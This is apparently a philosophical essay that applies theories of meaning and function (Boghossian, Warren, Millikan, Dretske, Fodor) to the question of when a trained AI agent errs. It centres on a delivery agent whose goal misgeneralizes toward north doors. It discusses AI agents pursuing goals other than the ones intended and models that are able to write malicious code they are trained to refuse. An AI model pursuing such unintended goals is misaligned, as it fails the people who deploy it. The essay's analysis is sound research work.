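Boghossian argued in 1989 that no acceptable description of good conditions exists. He was attacking theories on which a person's word or thought is about whatever she would apply it to under optimal conditions. Let O be those conditions, S any person and R any concept. The theory needs

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

In other words, under O nobody judges a bird to be a magpie unless it is one. His argument then runs as follows.

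1. The theory is supposed to explain what it is for a thought to be about magpies. So it must describe O without mentioning meanings, beliefs or anything else that has content.
2. What a person takes a bird to be depends on what else she believes. Someone who sees a currawong, a different bird, may judge it a magpie because she thinks that is what magpies look like, because she thinks all the birds nearby are magpies, or because she trusts the Pope and believes he has called this bird a magpie.
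3. There is no limit to the background beliefs that could lead from a currawong to the thought of a magpie. O has to guarantee that none of them is present.
4. To guarantee that without mentioning content, the theorist would need to say in purely physical or other non-mental terms what makes a state a belief that, for example, all the birds nearby are magpies.
5. Anyone who could do that would already have explained content and would have no use for the theory.

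*Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism* (Podlaskowski, 2010) separates two objections here, following the philosopher Alexander Miller. The "Infinity Objection" is that the theorist could never finish the list of interfering beliefs. The "Circularity Objection" is that the list would have to mention beliefs. The Infinity Objection has little force for a trained network, which has a fixed number of weights and a bounded input. It isn't decisive for people either, since the phrase "no false beliefs" covers an endless list. But that phrase takes belief and truth for granted, so the Circularity Objection remains.

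The delivery agent illustrates the circularity. The company can specify good light, a dry floor and a full battery in physical terms, and under those conditions the agent still goes to the north door. The first engineer says the conditions were not yet good, because the agent was working from a false assumption about where desks are. To find and remove that assumption, she has to know that the entry "north door" inside the network is a record of where the desk is, not an instruction about where to go, and this is what she and the second engineer disagree about. She could instead remove the entry whatever it is, along with anything else that keeps the agent from the desk, and the agent would reach the desk. But the same method would also get it to a potted plant, so reaching the desk this way doesn't show that the desk was its goal.

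### Warren's normal situations

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) tries to avoid the problem by asking for less. Boghossian had assumed that good conditions must rule out error altogether. Warren requires only that they make error rare. As Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, sets out the proposal, someone means addition by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum meets three conditions:

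- It operates in normal situations, in which nothing inside or outside her interferes with her general cognitive functioning.
- It is general, so she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of those situations.
- It is stable, so checking and rechecking tends to produce the same answer.

A normal situation is one in which, for example, the person answering isn't drunk or exhausted and the air is free of mind-altering chemicals. None of these conditions mentions addition. The word "interferes" may already assume a standard, though, since oxygen also affects how people answer. According to Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Warren replies that the human mind evolved and developed in air containing oxygen, so oxygen is part of the normal situation.

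The proposal works well for occasional slips. If a person forgets to carry in the seventeenth step of a long sum, Warren says, she has made a mistake in adding, because in normal situations she reliably carries at that step. Smith, however, never carries. If she drops the 1 when sober and well rested, and again each time she checks, she meets all three conditions for meaning carry-less addition, so her 28 is correct under the proposal.

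Berg gives a case of this kind, in which a woman can't tell elms from beeches and consistently calls both "elms", even in good light and with a clear head. On Warren's account she means "elm or beech". Yet she would agree that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them, so it is natural to say that she often gets it wrong. Perhaps her willingness to defer to people who know trees explains this, but then, as Berg says, the standard comes from outside her own dispositions. The delivery agent defers to nobody. If it heads for the north door in eight well-lit buildings and would do so again tomorrow, Warren's account supports the second engineer's view.

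The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Warren's conditions also fail to exclude rival functions. If Jones reliably answers with the sum, she might mean addition and be answering correctly, or she might mean one of infinitely many functions like quus and be answering incorrectly. Normal situations would have to guarantee that she means none of these rivals. According to the entry, it is unclear how they could do so unless their description already included the fact that she means addition.

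This objection is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that Warren's theory is false. On that theory, to mean addition is to have the disposition Warren describes, so nobody could have that disposition and mean quus. A critic needs an independent reason to think that what a person means can differ from what she is steadily disposed to do, and the case of the woman who confuses elms and beeches provides one.

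Berg also has a more technical argument that the test doesn't rule out every rival to addition. One rival matches addition except on prime-numbered attempts, when it follows quus. Someone who always gives the sum of 68 and 57 will depart from this rival on 25% of the first 100 attempts, but on only about 8% of the first million. The share keeps falling toward zero, so under a test that allows a vanishing share of exceptions, the answers fit the rival as well as they fit addition. Warren could prefer the function with no exceptions, but he allowed exceptions because real people make mistakes.

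The most general criticism is Guardo's Privilege problem, which is to explain why some dispositions and not others should fix what a person means. Even if Warren's conditions select dispositions that match addition perfectly, a sober person also has dispositions to give other answers when drunk. Replying that the selected dispositions give the right answers would be circular, because which answers are right depends on what the person means. Guardo thinks people expect a reason of this kind from any reductive theory. When neuroscientists claim that general knowledge is stored in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, they can point to patients with damage there and to brain scans. Warren has shown, at most, that if his favored dispositions set the standard, people mean roughly what everyone thought they meant.

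### Easier tasks

One defense, from Podlaskowski, tries to do without a complete list of good conditions. He proposes that a thought gets its content from a whole network of dispositions, such as the disposition to infer "there are magpies about" from "there are magpie droppings". The ways one belief can prompt another are then part of the explanation of content, so a theorist doesn't have to list them as interference and exclude them. This fairly answers the charge that dispositions can't account for how beliefs are connected. But the dispositions still have to operate "under appropriate conditions", and Podlaskowski doesn't commit himself to any account of those. Someone who trusts the Pope about birds is disposed to believe what he says about them, and Podlaskowski needs a reason to exclude that disposition from the network.

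The better defense is to consider an easier task. Båve (2020), in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, agrees with Kripke that meaning addition can't consist in being disposed to give every sum. He compares this to saying that someone understands "prime" only if she can tell, for every number, whether it is prime. He looks instead at what a person does when the task is so easy that mistakes hardly arise. His example is the concept *and*. Roughly, someone has it if she would immediately infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and the conjunction from its two parts, whenever she considers the inference and has no motivating reason against making it. Båve argues that these two conditions cover every psychological exception, including tiredness, drunkenness and eccentric theories of logic. To allow for a nerve cell that fails to fire, he adds that she need only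 make the inferences often enough.

This view gives plausible results for the two bad adders. The easiest case of addition is adding 1, which the carry-less adder gets right for 90 of the numbers from 0 to 99 and wrong for the 10 that end in 9. It always outputs 0 for 9 + 1, and no slip or overload explains that output. Smith, given nine marbles and then one more, would presumably count ten. By this test, Smith has grasped addition but is bad at long sums, while the network has not learned addition at all, and its 28 is correct carry-less arithmetic. Many people would agree with this description, and the view explains the difference without appealing to Smith's intentions or the designers' wishes.

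The drawback of Båve's account is that it freely uses mental notions, such as considering an inference and having a reason against it. That is reasonable for people, who undoubtedly do both, and the account isn't circular, because it never uses the concept *and* to explain what it is to have that concept. But it is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what would count as a network considering anything.

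The same problem affects an easy test of the delivery agent's goal. The company could put the agent in an empty hall with the desk at one end and the north door at the other. If the agent went to the door with the desk in plain view, the second engineer's account would seem much more plausible. But the first engineer could say that the agent doesn't recognize a desk that stands away from a door. The choice is easy only for an agent that recognizes both the desk and the door, so the company has to know something about what the agent perceives before the test can reveal its goal.

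### Success when a model tries

AI researchers rely on a version of the favorable-conditions view when they measure what a model can do. Because a low score may only mean that the question was badly worded, they try better prompts, let the model do more computation before it answers, or fine-tune it on a small set of examples. They then treat the improved score as the better measure of its capability.

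Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an analysis that suits this practice. Drawing on philosophical work about human abilities, they propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes luck. A model that guesses among four options will get about 25 out of 100 questions right, but that score is no evidence that it can answer them. The "if it tried" clause means that failing without trying doesn't show a lack of capability. A model trained to refuse requests for malicious code produces none, but it may still be able to write it.

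The quotation marks around "tried" matter because the word ordinarily presupposes a goal. Suppose the company wants to know whether the delivery agent could reach desks in the eight buildings. If the first engineer is right, the agent tried to reach the desk eight times and failed every time, which is strong evidence that it couldn't. If the second engineer is right, it never tried, and the trips are no evidence either way. So the company has to know what the agent was trying to do before it can use the trips as evidence of what the agent can do. But researchers wanted the notion of capability partly to decide whether an agent had failed at the intended goal or pursued another one.

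An evaluator can avoid the circularity by using the setup in place of the model's goal to decide what counts as trying. A language model counts as trying to translate a letter if someone has clearly asked for a translation and the output is recognizably an attempt at one. This is sensible for most purposes, because the evaluator has chosen the task and wants to know how well the model can do it. But it makes "trying" depend on what people have asked or trained the model to do. The evaluator may find that the delivery agent can reach desks once somebody has got it to try, without learning whether it had been aiming at desks all along or had never done so before.

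### Obstacles and the tasks they obstruct

In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. One bias they describe is overlooking "auxiliary factors" that can make a model perform badly even though it has the competence being tested. Researchers routinely allow for such factors in people. When a child fails a counting test because she didn't understand the instructions, they don't conclude that she can't count, but it is tempting to conclude from a model's wrong answer that it lacks the competence.

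A question can, for instance, require a second skill besides the one being tested. A model that has to report in an unfamiliar code whether a sentence is grammatical may fail because of the code. A model may also have to answer a long multiplication problem immediately when it could have solved it by writing out the steps.

These explanations are credible because evaluators can check them separately. If too little room for working causes the multiplication errors, then extra room should also help with other tasks that need many steps, and it should make little difference to naming a capital city. This evidence doesn't depend on knowing what the model was aiming at. Defenders of the favorable-conditions view can therefore identify some kinds of interference without first deciding which answers are correct, which they couldn't do in the argument about magpies.

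A factor counts as an obstacle only relative to some task. The carry-less adder's missing connection, for example, is an obstacle only if the task is addition. We can't identify it as an obstacle by checking whether it also spoils performance on other tasks, because the network has only one task. Evaluators of language models seldom notice that obstacles depend on the task, because they set the task themselves. But they can't use a list of obstacles to work out which task a system was engaged in, because they need to know the task to draw up the list.

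### Prompts, extra computation and new weights

The three ways of improving a model's score are not equally good evidence of what the model was already disposed to do. Guardo contrasts an ordinary glass with a diamond cup. The glass is fragile, or disposed to break, because of its current structure. The diamond cup would also break if someone first rearranged its structure into that of ordinary glass and then struck it, but that doesn't mean the cup as it is now is disposed to break.

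Better prompts and extra computation don't change a model's weights, so whatever the model does with them is something it was already disposed to do in those circumstances. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so strictly speaking the improved performance belongs to a different network. It may still be informative about the original network if only a little tuning was needed. Shah and colleagues use quick tuning as their test of capability for a similar reason.

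How much fine-tuning reveals about an agent's aim depends on comparisons between training runs. Suppose training a delivery agent from scratch takes 50,000 practice trips, and the existing agent learns to find desks anywhere in another 40. The original weights must have contained most of what the task requires. The company could then train a second copy to go to fire extinguishers. If that also took 40 trips, the speed would reflect general skill at getting around buildings and would not be evidence that the agent had been after desks. If it took 4,000, something in the network already favored desks. That could be an aim, or it could be an ability to recognize desks, which the agent might have learned by using them as landmarks on the way to the door.

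In a more direct experiment, the company could train the agent to report where the desk is, without rewarding it for going there, and then see where it walks. If it now walked to the desk, the first engineer could say that the training had taught it only the desk's location, so it must already have had the aim of going there. This would be good evidence for her view, though not conclusive, because the same weights may produce both the reports and the movements, and training one can unintentionally change the other.

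The same question arises with prompts. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, the language model Gopher asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. One could try to stop this in at least two ways, by telling the model that some expressions contain no unknowns or by telling it not to ask unnecessary questions. If the first prompt were enough, a misreading of the task would be the more natural explanation. If only the second worked, asking would look more like part of what the model was trying to do. The two prompts differ only in degree, because a language model may well take a statement of fact as a hint about what the user wants.

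A prompt that improves a model's answers is only one of many that change them. The same model, with the same weights, might also be disposed to give wrong sums when a prompt asks it to play a hopeless student. Most people would say that the student prompt gives the model a new aim and the helpful prompt brings out its real one. Guardo's question applies here with little change. If the reason for preferring the helpful prompt is that it produces the answers the developers wanted, then the standard comes from what the developers wanted, and the favorable conditions only help people apply it.

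### A look around the lobby

Suppose the company leaves the delivery agent's weights unchanged but makes it turn a full circle in the lobby before it sets off. The desk is visible from there in all ten buildings. The company runs the agent in each building again, and then twice more as a check, once with the desk removed and once with a sofa in its place.

| What the agent sees in the lobby | Where it goes | First engineer's explanation | Second engineer's explanation |
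|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular, because it sets off at once | North door in eight buildings, stuck in two | It wants the desk and assumes it is by the north door | It goes to the north door unless it has seen a desk |
| The desk | Desk in all ten | It wants the desk and now knows where it is | It goes to a desk if it has seen one |
| An empty space | North door in eight, stuck in two | It falls back on its assumption | It has seen no desk |
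| A sofa | North door in eight, stuck in two | It can tell a sofa from a desk | It has seen no desk |

The intended behavior has returned, and the sofa rules out the idea that the agent simply heads for any large object it has seen. The favorable-conditions view therefore seems to support the first engineer. She can also defend her choice of conditions without mentioning desks, because more information generally helps an agent get what it is after, whatever that is. If the agent had simply been after the north door, looking around the lobby should have helped it get there or made no difference, but the agent stopped going there.

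The second engineer answers that the agent's goal had two parts, which always led to the same place in training. She might compare the agent to someone whose rule is to carry an umbrella when it rains and a hat when it doesn't. Rain changes what that person carries, but it doesn't show that carrying a hat yesterday was a mistake. Similarly, on her account, the agent's goal depends on whether it sees a desk, whereas the first engineer thinks the goal stays the same and the sight of a desk is evidence about how to reach it.

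More tests could make the two-part goal harder to defend. The company could tell the agent where the desk is by a map, a radio signal or an arrow on the floor. If it went to the desk every time, the second engineer would have to keep lengthening her rule, or shorten it to "go to the desk if you have any information about where it is, and otherwise to the north door". She would then have conceded that the agent pursues desks whenever it can locate them, and the engineers would disagree only about the eight original trips. But the first engineer has to count a second mistake on each of those trips, because the agent stood still after finding no desk at the north door. If it wanted the desk, it had good reason to look around, and the lobby test shows that looking around was all it needed to do.

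## The view that design or training history sets the standard

A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, even if nothing could restart it, because its function comes from the history of hearts and not from what this one can do. On the history view, the delivery agent's eight trips to the north door were mistakes if the company built the agent to reach the desk, or if training shaped it by rewarding arrival there. The trips could be mistakes even if the agent would never go to the desk under any favorable conditions.

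### Functions by design and by selection

A laptop trackpad's function is to move the cursor because its makers designed it to do that. A trackpad that left the factory broken has the same function but fails to perform it. Most people think of machines this way, which is why Kripke had to ask what would happen to the idea of a malfunction if nobody had designed the machine.

According to "etiological" theories, which explain functions by their causes, the heart gets its function from natural selection rather than from a designer. Its function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a definition that Karen Neander proposed in 1991. Roughly, a body part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's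 ancestors reproduce and so led natural selection to favor the genes for it. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands did. Defenders of such functions generally agree that a gland's function doesn't imply anything about what the gland ought to do without a further premise.

David Papineau and Fred Dretske both allow that learning, like evolution, can create functions. Justin Garson argues that structures can gain functions without reproducing, as long as some last longer than others because of their effects. Training a network seems to meet this condition, since it strengthens some connections and weakens others according to the reward. The delivery agent could therefore have two functions, one from the company's intentions and one from the rewards that shaped its weights.

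### Millikan's hoverflies

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used functions by selection to answer Kripke's sceptic. Her main example is a male hoverfly that sees a female pass. He doesn't fly at her but turns onto a course that will intercept her, and the size of the turn follows a rule:

turn = *a* − *v*/10 ± 180°

Here *a* is the angle of her image from the center of his retina, and *v* is the image's speed in degrees per second. If her image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, he turns through 130°. Nothing in the fly states this rule, but Millikan argues that following it is one of his "biological purposes", because his ancestors caught females by following it.

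A sceptic can propose a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly rule except that the fly does nothing when the image moves at between 500° and 510° per second. If no female's image ever moved at those speeds, both rules fit every successful chase in history. Millikan replies that the exception does nothing to explain those successes. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of its fur, not its color.

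She then supposes that all hoverflies have a blind spot at exactly those speeds, so the quoverfly rule describes what every hoverfly is disposed to do. But sitting still in response to those speeds never helped a hoverfly reproduce, so a fly that does so fails to achieve its purpose, even though any other fly would do the same. This is a real answer to the error problem because it allows a whole species to share a mistake.

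People learn arithmetic rather than inherit it, so Millikan has to say more about "plus". She agrees with Kripke's sceptic that an inner instruction would need interpreting, and argues that the most basic purposes must therefore be unexpressed, like the fly's. In her view, people form their meaning of "plus" by applying evolved ways of forming concepts to what they are taught. She leaves the details to psychologists. She also assumes an objective difference between natural properties and contrived ones, since otherwise the sceptic could claim that the quoverfly rule is simpler than the hoverfly rule.

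A network's function by selection depends on its training examples. None of the carry-less adder's training pairs required a carry, so carrying never contributed to its success. By Millikan's test, an explanation of that success can leave out carrying, much like the exception in the quoverfly rule. The network's function by selection would then be to add each column separately, and 28 would be the correct answer to 19 + 19. But its function by design is addition, so 28 is wrong by that standard.

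### Coins, flies and frogs

In CoinRun, design and training history seem to give the agent the same function, since the designers wanted it to reach the coin and rewarded nothing else. Training strengthened the agent's habits because they led to the coin. Reaching the end wall accompanied success but brought no reward, so it was more like the heart's thumping than its pumping. An agent that runs past a coin has therefore failed to do what training selected it to do.

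A system can fail in this way even when none of its parts is faulty. Millikan distinguishes a male hoverfly's "proximal" rule, about how to respond to an image on his retina, from the "distal" rule it serves, which is to catch any female he sees. Males also dart after pebbles and distant birds, and when they do, they follow the proximal rule perfectly but fail to follow the distal one. Something can have a purpose even if it rarely achieves it. Sperm tails are for reaching an egg, though very few sperm reach one. By analogy, the CoinRun agent follows a proximal rule of moving right and fails at the distal task of reaching the coin.

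The problem is that this reasoning counts every misgeneralized goal as a mistake. In every case of goal misgeneralization, training rewarded the intended goal. If what training rewarded sets the standard, then skilled pursuit of any other goal is a failure by definition, and the second engineer could never be right about the delivery agent. Using the designers' intentions as the standard has the same result more directly, because every output that departs from them is then a mistake.

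But philosophers disagree about what selection selects for. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish detecting flies from detecting small, dark, moving things if the two always occur together. The usual reply is that selection depends on which feature played a causal role, as with the heart's pumping and thumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply isn't enough, because the thing's movement triggered the frog's tongue and its nutrients fed the frog, so both features played a causal role.

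Millikan concludes that the frog's inner signal represents food, because the system that uses the signal helped frogs survive only when food was there. On a rival causal theory, the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes never responded to nutritional value and so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. The two theories also differ about an agent that never learned to detect coins. Millikan's approach would favor reading the agent's signals as representing the coin, while the causal theory would favor whatever features of the level the agent responded to.

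Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the difference. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in that state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it represents red, and points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly approach it.

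Millikan accepts the consequence, and Carolyn Price defends it, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Pietroski's description still seems more natural, because the kimu may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognize one. A kimu that reaches the flag has found what it was looking for, even though this will probably get it killed. If that is right, a creature's goal can differ from the effect that made its trait successful.

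### The company's standard and the agent's own

A courier who steals a parcel has failed his employer, but his theft may have gone as planned. The company can likewise judge the delivery agent by whether it reaches the desk, whatever the agent is pursuing. Both engineers can agree that all ten trips failed by the company's standard. They disagree about the standard set by the agent's own goal.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply historical theories of function to AI systems without committing to any of them. They use such a theory to explain how a state of an AI system could count as attributing a property to something, such as being a high-risk borrower. They list three possible sources for the system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes its own equivalent of survival, and the goals of the people and the system taken as a whole. On all three,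 the delivery agent's purpose is arguably to bring parcels to the desk. The company wanted parcels there, the agent's habits survived training because they led there, and the company and agent together have the goal of delivering parcels. None of the three clearly allows the agent to have a different goal.

Cappelen and Dever's example of a bank shows that a standard can change with training. A network first learns to flag loans that borrowers won't repay. Its developers then retrain it to minimize the money lost, so that missing a large default counts for more than missing a small one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers will default, 20 of them on large loans, and the retrained network flags 19 of the large defaults and 3 of the small ones. It misses 78 defaults if it is a detector of all defaults, but makes only 4 errors if it is a detector of costly ones, missing one large default and flagging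 three small ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if retraining has changed what the network detects, it isn't making more mistakes than before.

This works well when the developers meant to change the standard. It helps less when an agent departs from a standard its developers still hold, because the training signal hasn't changed.

### Can a learned part have a purpose of its own?

Cappelen and Dever also give a reason not to infer a system's goal directly from its reward. Suppose a bank asks a financial adviser to pick loans that will improve its finances, and he does it well. Saying that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances doesn't explain what he looks for in an application. He must be looking for some other feature, and the bank's request explains why he looks for it. A network trained on the bank's overall profits may likewise respond to a feature that nobody has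 identified. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they add that this feature could be a category that no human language has a word for.

Millikan's account allows learned purposes to work against the evolved purposes they came from. A rat that falls ill after eating will avoid any food with that taste, an evolved habit that protects it from poison. If it falls ill after eating soap, avoiding soap becomes one of its purposes, even if an infection caused the illness and soap is harmless. If it instead falls ill after eating corn, and has nothing else to eat, it may starve while doing what it has learned to do.

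The delivery agent might have acquired the purpose of going to the north door in the same way. However, the rat's rule about soap follows logically from its general rule and the fact that it fell ill after eating soap, whereas the training algorithm's rule implies neither "go to the desk" nor "go to the door". The algorithm's rule is roughly to make rewarded actions more likely in similar circumstances, and every rewarded trip went to both the desk and the door. So the algorithm could give the agent a purpose in buildings like those it trained in without determining any purpose for the other ten buildings.

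A part of the network is an easier case. Suppose some of its connections respond to north doors, and training kept them because finding the door helped the agent earn its reward. Their function is to detect doors, and they did so on all eight trips. But a part can work properly while the whole fails, as when a heart pumps normally in someone who is bleeding to death. The second engineer is right only if the door is the agent's goal, and having a part whose function is to detect doors doesn't establish that.

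Papineau's theory would tend to support the first engineer's account, on which the delivery agent desires to reach the desk and has a false belief about where it is. Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favor it. A belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the desire, so someone whose hunger sends her to the fridge believes that there is food in it. But the network may have no separate states for belief and desire, and Papineau thinks that what a creature represents is indeterminate if it lacks them.

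The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether creatures always want what benefited their ancestors. Someone may want sex and not babies, even though evolution may have selected for having babies. We wouldn't say that a couple using contraception had made a mistake about how to get a baby. If evolution can produce a desire for the means without a desire for the end, training can presumably produce an agent that wants the door and not the desk. The second engineer would then be right, but we couldn't show this by pointing out that training rewarded arrival at the desk.

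### Dretske's learning period

Dretske tried to explain the content of a learned state by what happened while the creature was learning it. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) starts from a strict definition, on which a signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal, the probability that it is F is 1, so no signal can carry false information. But during learning, an inner state can acquire the role of carrying the information that something is F. If the state later occurs when the thing is not F, it fails in that role, and the creature has a false belief. In Dretske's later version, as Stich describes it, conditioning makes the state cause a movement because of what the state indicates.

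Lecture notes from the University of Houston illustrate the idea with mice and shrews. A creature learns to respond to mice with a certain inner state, and later a shrew triggers that state. The shrew "poaches" on a connection that the creature formed with mice, so the response is an error.

The delivery agent has no such connection, because doors and desks occurred together throughout its training. Dretske says accidental correlations don't carry information. If every sphere in an area happens to be plastic, a state that responds to spheres doesn't carry the information that something is plastic. So if the desks were by north doors by chance, a state that responded to those doors was about doors, which supports the second engineer. If an architect always put them there on purpose, the state could have carried information about desks too. It would be odd for the agent's goal to depend on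 an architect's reasons, which never affected its training.

In *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, Fodor (1984) objected that Dretske overlooks what *would* have happened if a shrew had run past during learning. It would have set off the same state that mice did, so the creature was already forming a connection with mice or shrews, and there is no reason to say that it learned to detect only mice. Fodor also doubted that there was a principled line between learning to use a symbol and using it afterwards.

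Many trained networks do have such a line, because training ends after a particular update and the weights don't change afterward. This answers Fodor's doubt about the line, at least for agents that don't keep learning in use, but it makes his other objection easier to test. Engineers could take a copy of the delivery agent saved halfway through training, put it in a building where the desk had moved, and see where it went. If it went to the north door, the agent already had the disposition that Dretske would have to call an error once training ended.

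Dretske could reply that training would have changed that disposition, because the trip would have earned no reward and the algorithm would have adjusted the weights. The agent's first response to a moved desk, before any correction, shows what the network was disposed to do at the time. After enough correction it would probably go to the desk, much as CoinRun agents learned to find the coin when it was elsewhere in 2% of their training levels. But the reward determines the direction of the correction. If the company had begun rewarding trips to the fire extinguisher, the same network might have learned to go there. The corrected response therefore shows what standard the company was enforcing, which both engineers already knew.

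Freezing the weights also undermines another of Dretske's replies. Oxygen kills certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free mud. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The bacteria may have misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud is, or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signals could count as what it represents instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is finite. A network with frozen weights can no longer learn, so its list is complete before it is first used.

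Dretske's strict definition also seems to rule out error during learning, because it requires that a state never occur in that period without what it indicates. The Houston notes call this backwards, since learners make the most mistakes. The definition fits networks especially badly, because training works by measuring their errors, and even after training the delivery agent failed to deliver a few parcels. Millikan's theory avoids this problem because it requires only that a signal was right often enough to be useful.

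### A duplicate with no past

If history sets the standard, an exact duplicate with no history can't make mistakes. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that forms by a freak accident and matches Davidson particle for particle. On theories like Millikan's, Swampman's brain has no functions and his thoughts have no content, although Davidson's friends would notice no difference. The equivalent for the delivery agent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match its weights. An agent running on that file would go to the same doors and get stuck in the same corridors, but getting stuck wouldn't count as a mistake.

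Copying the agent's weights to another robot doesn't create this problem, because the copy has a history. Its weights come from the original's training, much as an animal's heart comes from its ancestors' hearts.

Defenders of the history view reply that intuitions about Swampman are unreliable, since nothing so well organized arises by accident in nature. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the fuel. He argued that the gauge isn't broken, because it was never supposed to do anything. This seems right for the gauge but is harder to accept for the random delivery agent, which an engineer would debug in the same way as the original. The company could give the agent a function by putting it to work, but this would supply only the company's standard.

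The history view can judge identical agents differently, as a less fanciful example of a duplicate shows. Suppose a second company trains an agent in the same buildings but rewards it for reaching the north door. It uses the same starting weights and the same random choices, and in every building the agent reaches the door and the desk at the same moment. Each trip earns the same reward at both companies, so the algorithm makes the same adjustments and the two agents finish with identical weights. On the history view, the first company's agent makes eight mistakes in the new buildings, while the second company's agent succeeds on the same eight trips.

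A defender of this view can compare the agents to a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery, which differ only in where they came from. The comparison fairly describes what each company can demand of its agent. But the two agents would respond identically to every building, sign and change to their weights. If calling a failure goal misgeneralization is supposed to help engineers predict what an agent will do or decide how to repair it, both agents should get the same diagnosis.

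## The view that the network's own workings set the standard

Two agents with identical weights work the same way, even if their makers rewarded different behavior. So if a network's own workings set the standard, either both agents are making mistakes or neither is. On one version of this view, an output is a mistake if the network contains a mechanism for the right answer and something interferes with it. On another, an output is a mistake if the system would correct it itself.

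### A blocked mechanism

The first version can classify networks differently even when they give the same outputs. The carry-less adder has no part that works out a carry, so nothing blocked the right answer when it gave 28 for 19 + 19, and 28 isn't a mistake. Suppose a second network gives the same answer to every pair of numbers, but one of its parts does work out whether to carry. The result never reaches the tens column because the connection to that column has a weight of zero. If engineers raise that weight, the network adds correctly. It seems natural to call this network an adder with a fault.

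Engineers need a way to identify such a part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose one, using a theory called causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm if some translation from its internal states to the algorithm's variables preserves the effects of interventions:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, i is a change to its internal states, and τ translates the result into the algorithm's terms. H is the algorithm, and ω(i) is the matching change to its variables. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm.

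*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 doesn't. If someone works out 27 + 64 by the usual method but uses the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, the answer drops from 91 to 81. Engineers can similarly copy part of a network's internal state from when it computes 18 + 11 and insert it when the network computes 27 + 64. If the network's answer also drops to 81, they have some evidence that this part represents the carry.

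Scientists can't freely record and alter what happens inside a brain. Geiger and colleagues point out that with artificial networks, only computing power limits what researchers can record and alter. That is close to the access Kripke's sceptic grants, so networks are a good place to look for the fact he claims is missing.

### Errors that depend on successes

A network may contain mechanisms for several answers, so finding one for the right answer doesn't show that the network was aiming for that answer. Jerry Fodor's theory of mental content suggests a way to choose between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published the theory in 1987 and refined it in 1990 to solve the disjunction problem, which Boghossian's "horse or cow" illustrates. In another example of the problem, dogs and badly lit foxes both set off the same inner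 symbol.

Fodor's answer was asymmetric dependence. Foxes set off the symbol only because dogs do and some foxes look like dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too. But if foxes stopped, perhaps because the creature had learned to recognize them, dogs would still set it off. The fox connection depends on the dog connection and not the reverse, so the symbol means "dog", and applying it to a fox is a mistake.

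Engineers could adapt this idea to test the delivery agent. Suppose an inner state sends the agent toward whatever triggered it, and both desks and north doors trigger that state. The engineers could block the connection from desks to the state and check whether north doors still trigger it, then do the same test in reverse.

| With the desk connection blocked | With the door connection blocked | Dependence | The eight trips to the door |
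|---|---|---|---|
| Doors no longer attract the agent | Desks still attract it | Doors depend on desks | Mistakes |
| Doors still attract it | Desks no longer attract it | Desks depend on doors | Successes |
| Doors still attract it | Desks still attract it | Neither depends on the other | Successes, because the door is a target in its own right |
| Doors no longer attract it | Desks no longer attract it | Each depends on the other | No verdict |

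The test needs neither a list of favorable conditions nor a training history. The agent may have started going to north doors because desks were there, but the dependence Fodor describes is between the connections as they are now, and the habit may no longer depend on desks.

Blocking one connection without affecting others would be difficult. Desks and doors both have straight edges, so the network might detect both with the same units. Removing those units would produce the result in the last row of the table, but that result wouldn't be evidence about the agent's target. Engineers could check for this problem by testing whether the agent still recognizes other objects with straight edges, such as filing cabinets. They would also have to choose between cutting connections and retraining the agent to ignore desks, and the two methods might give different results.

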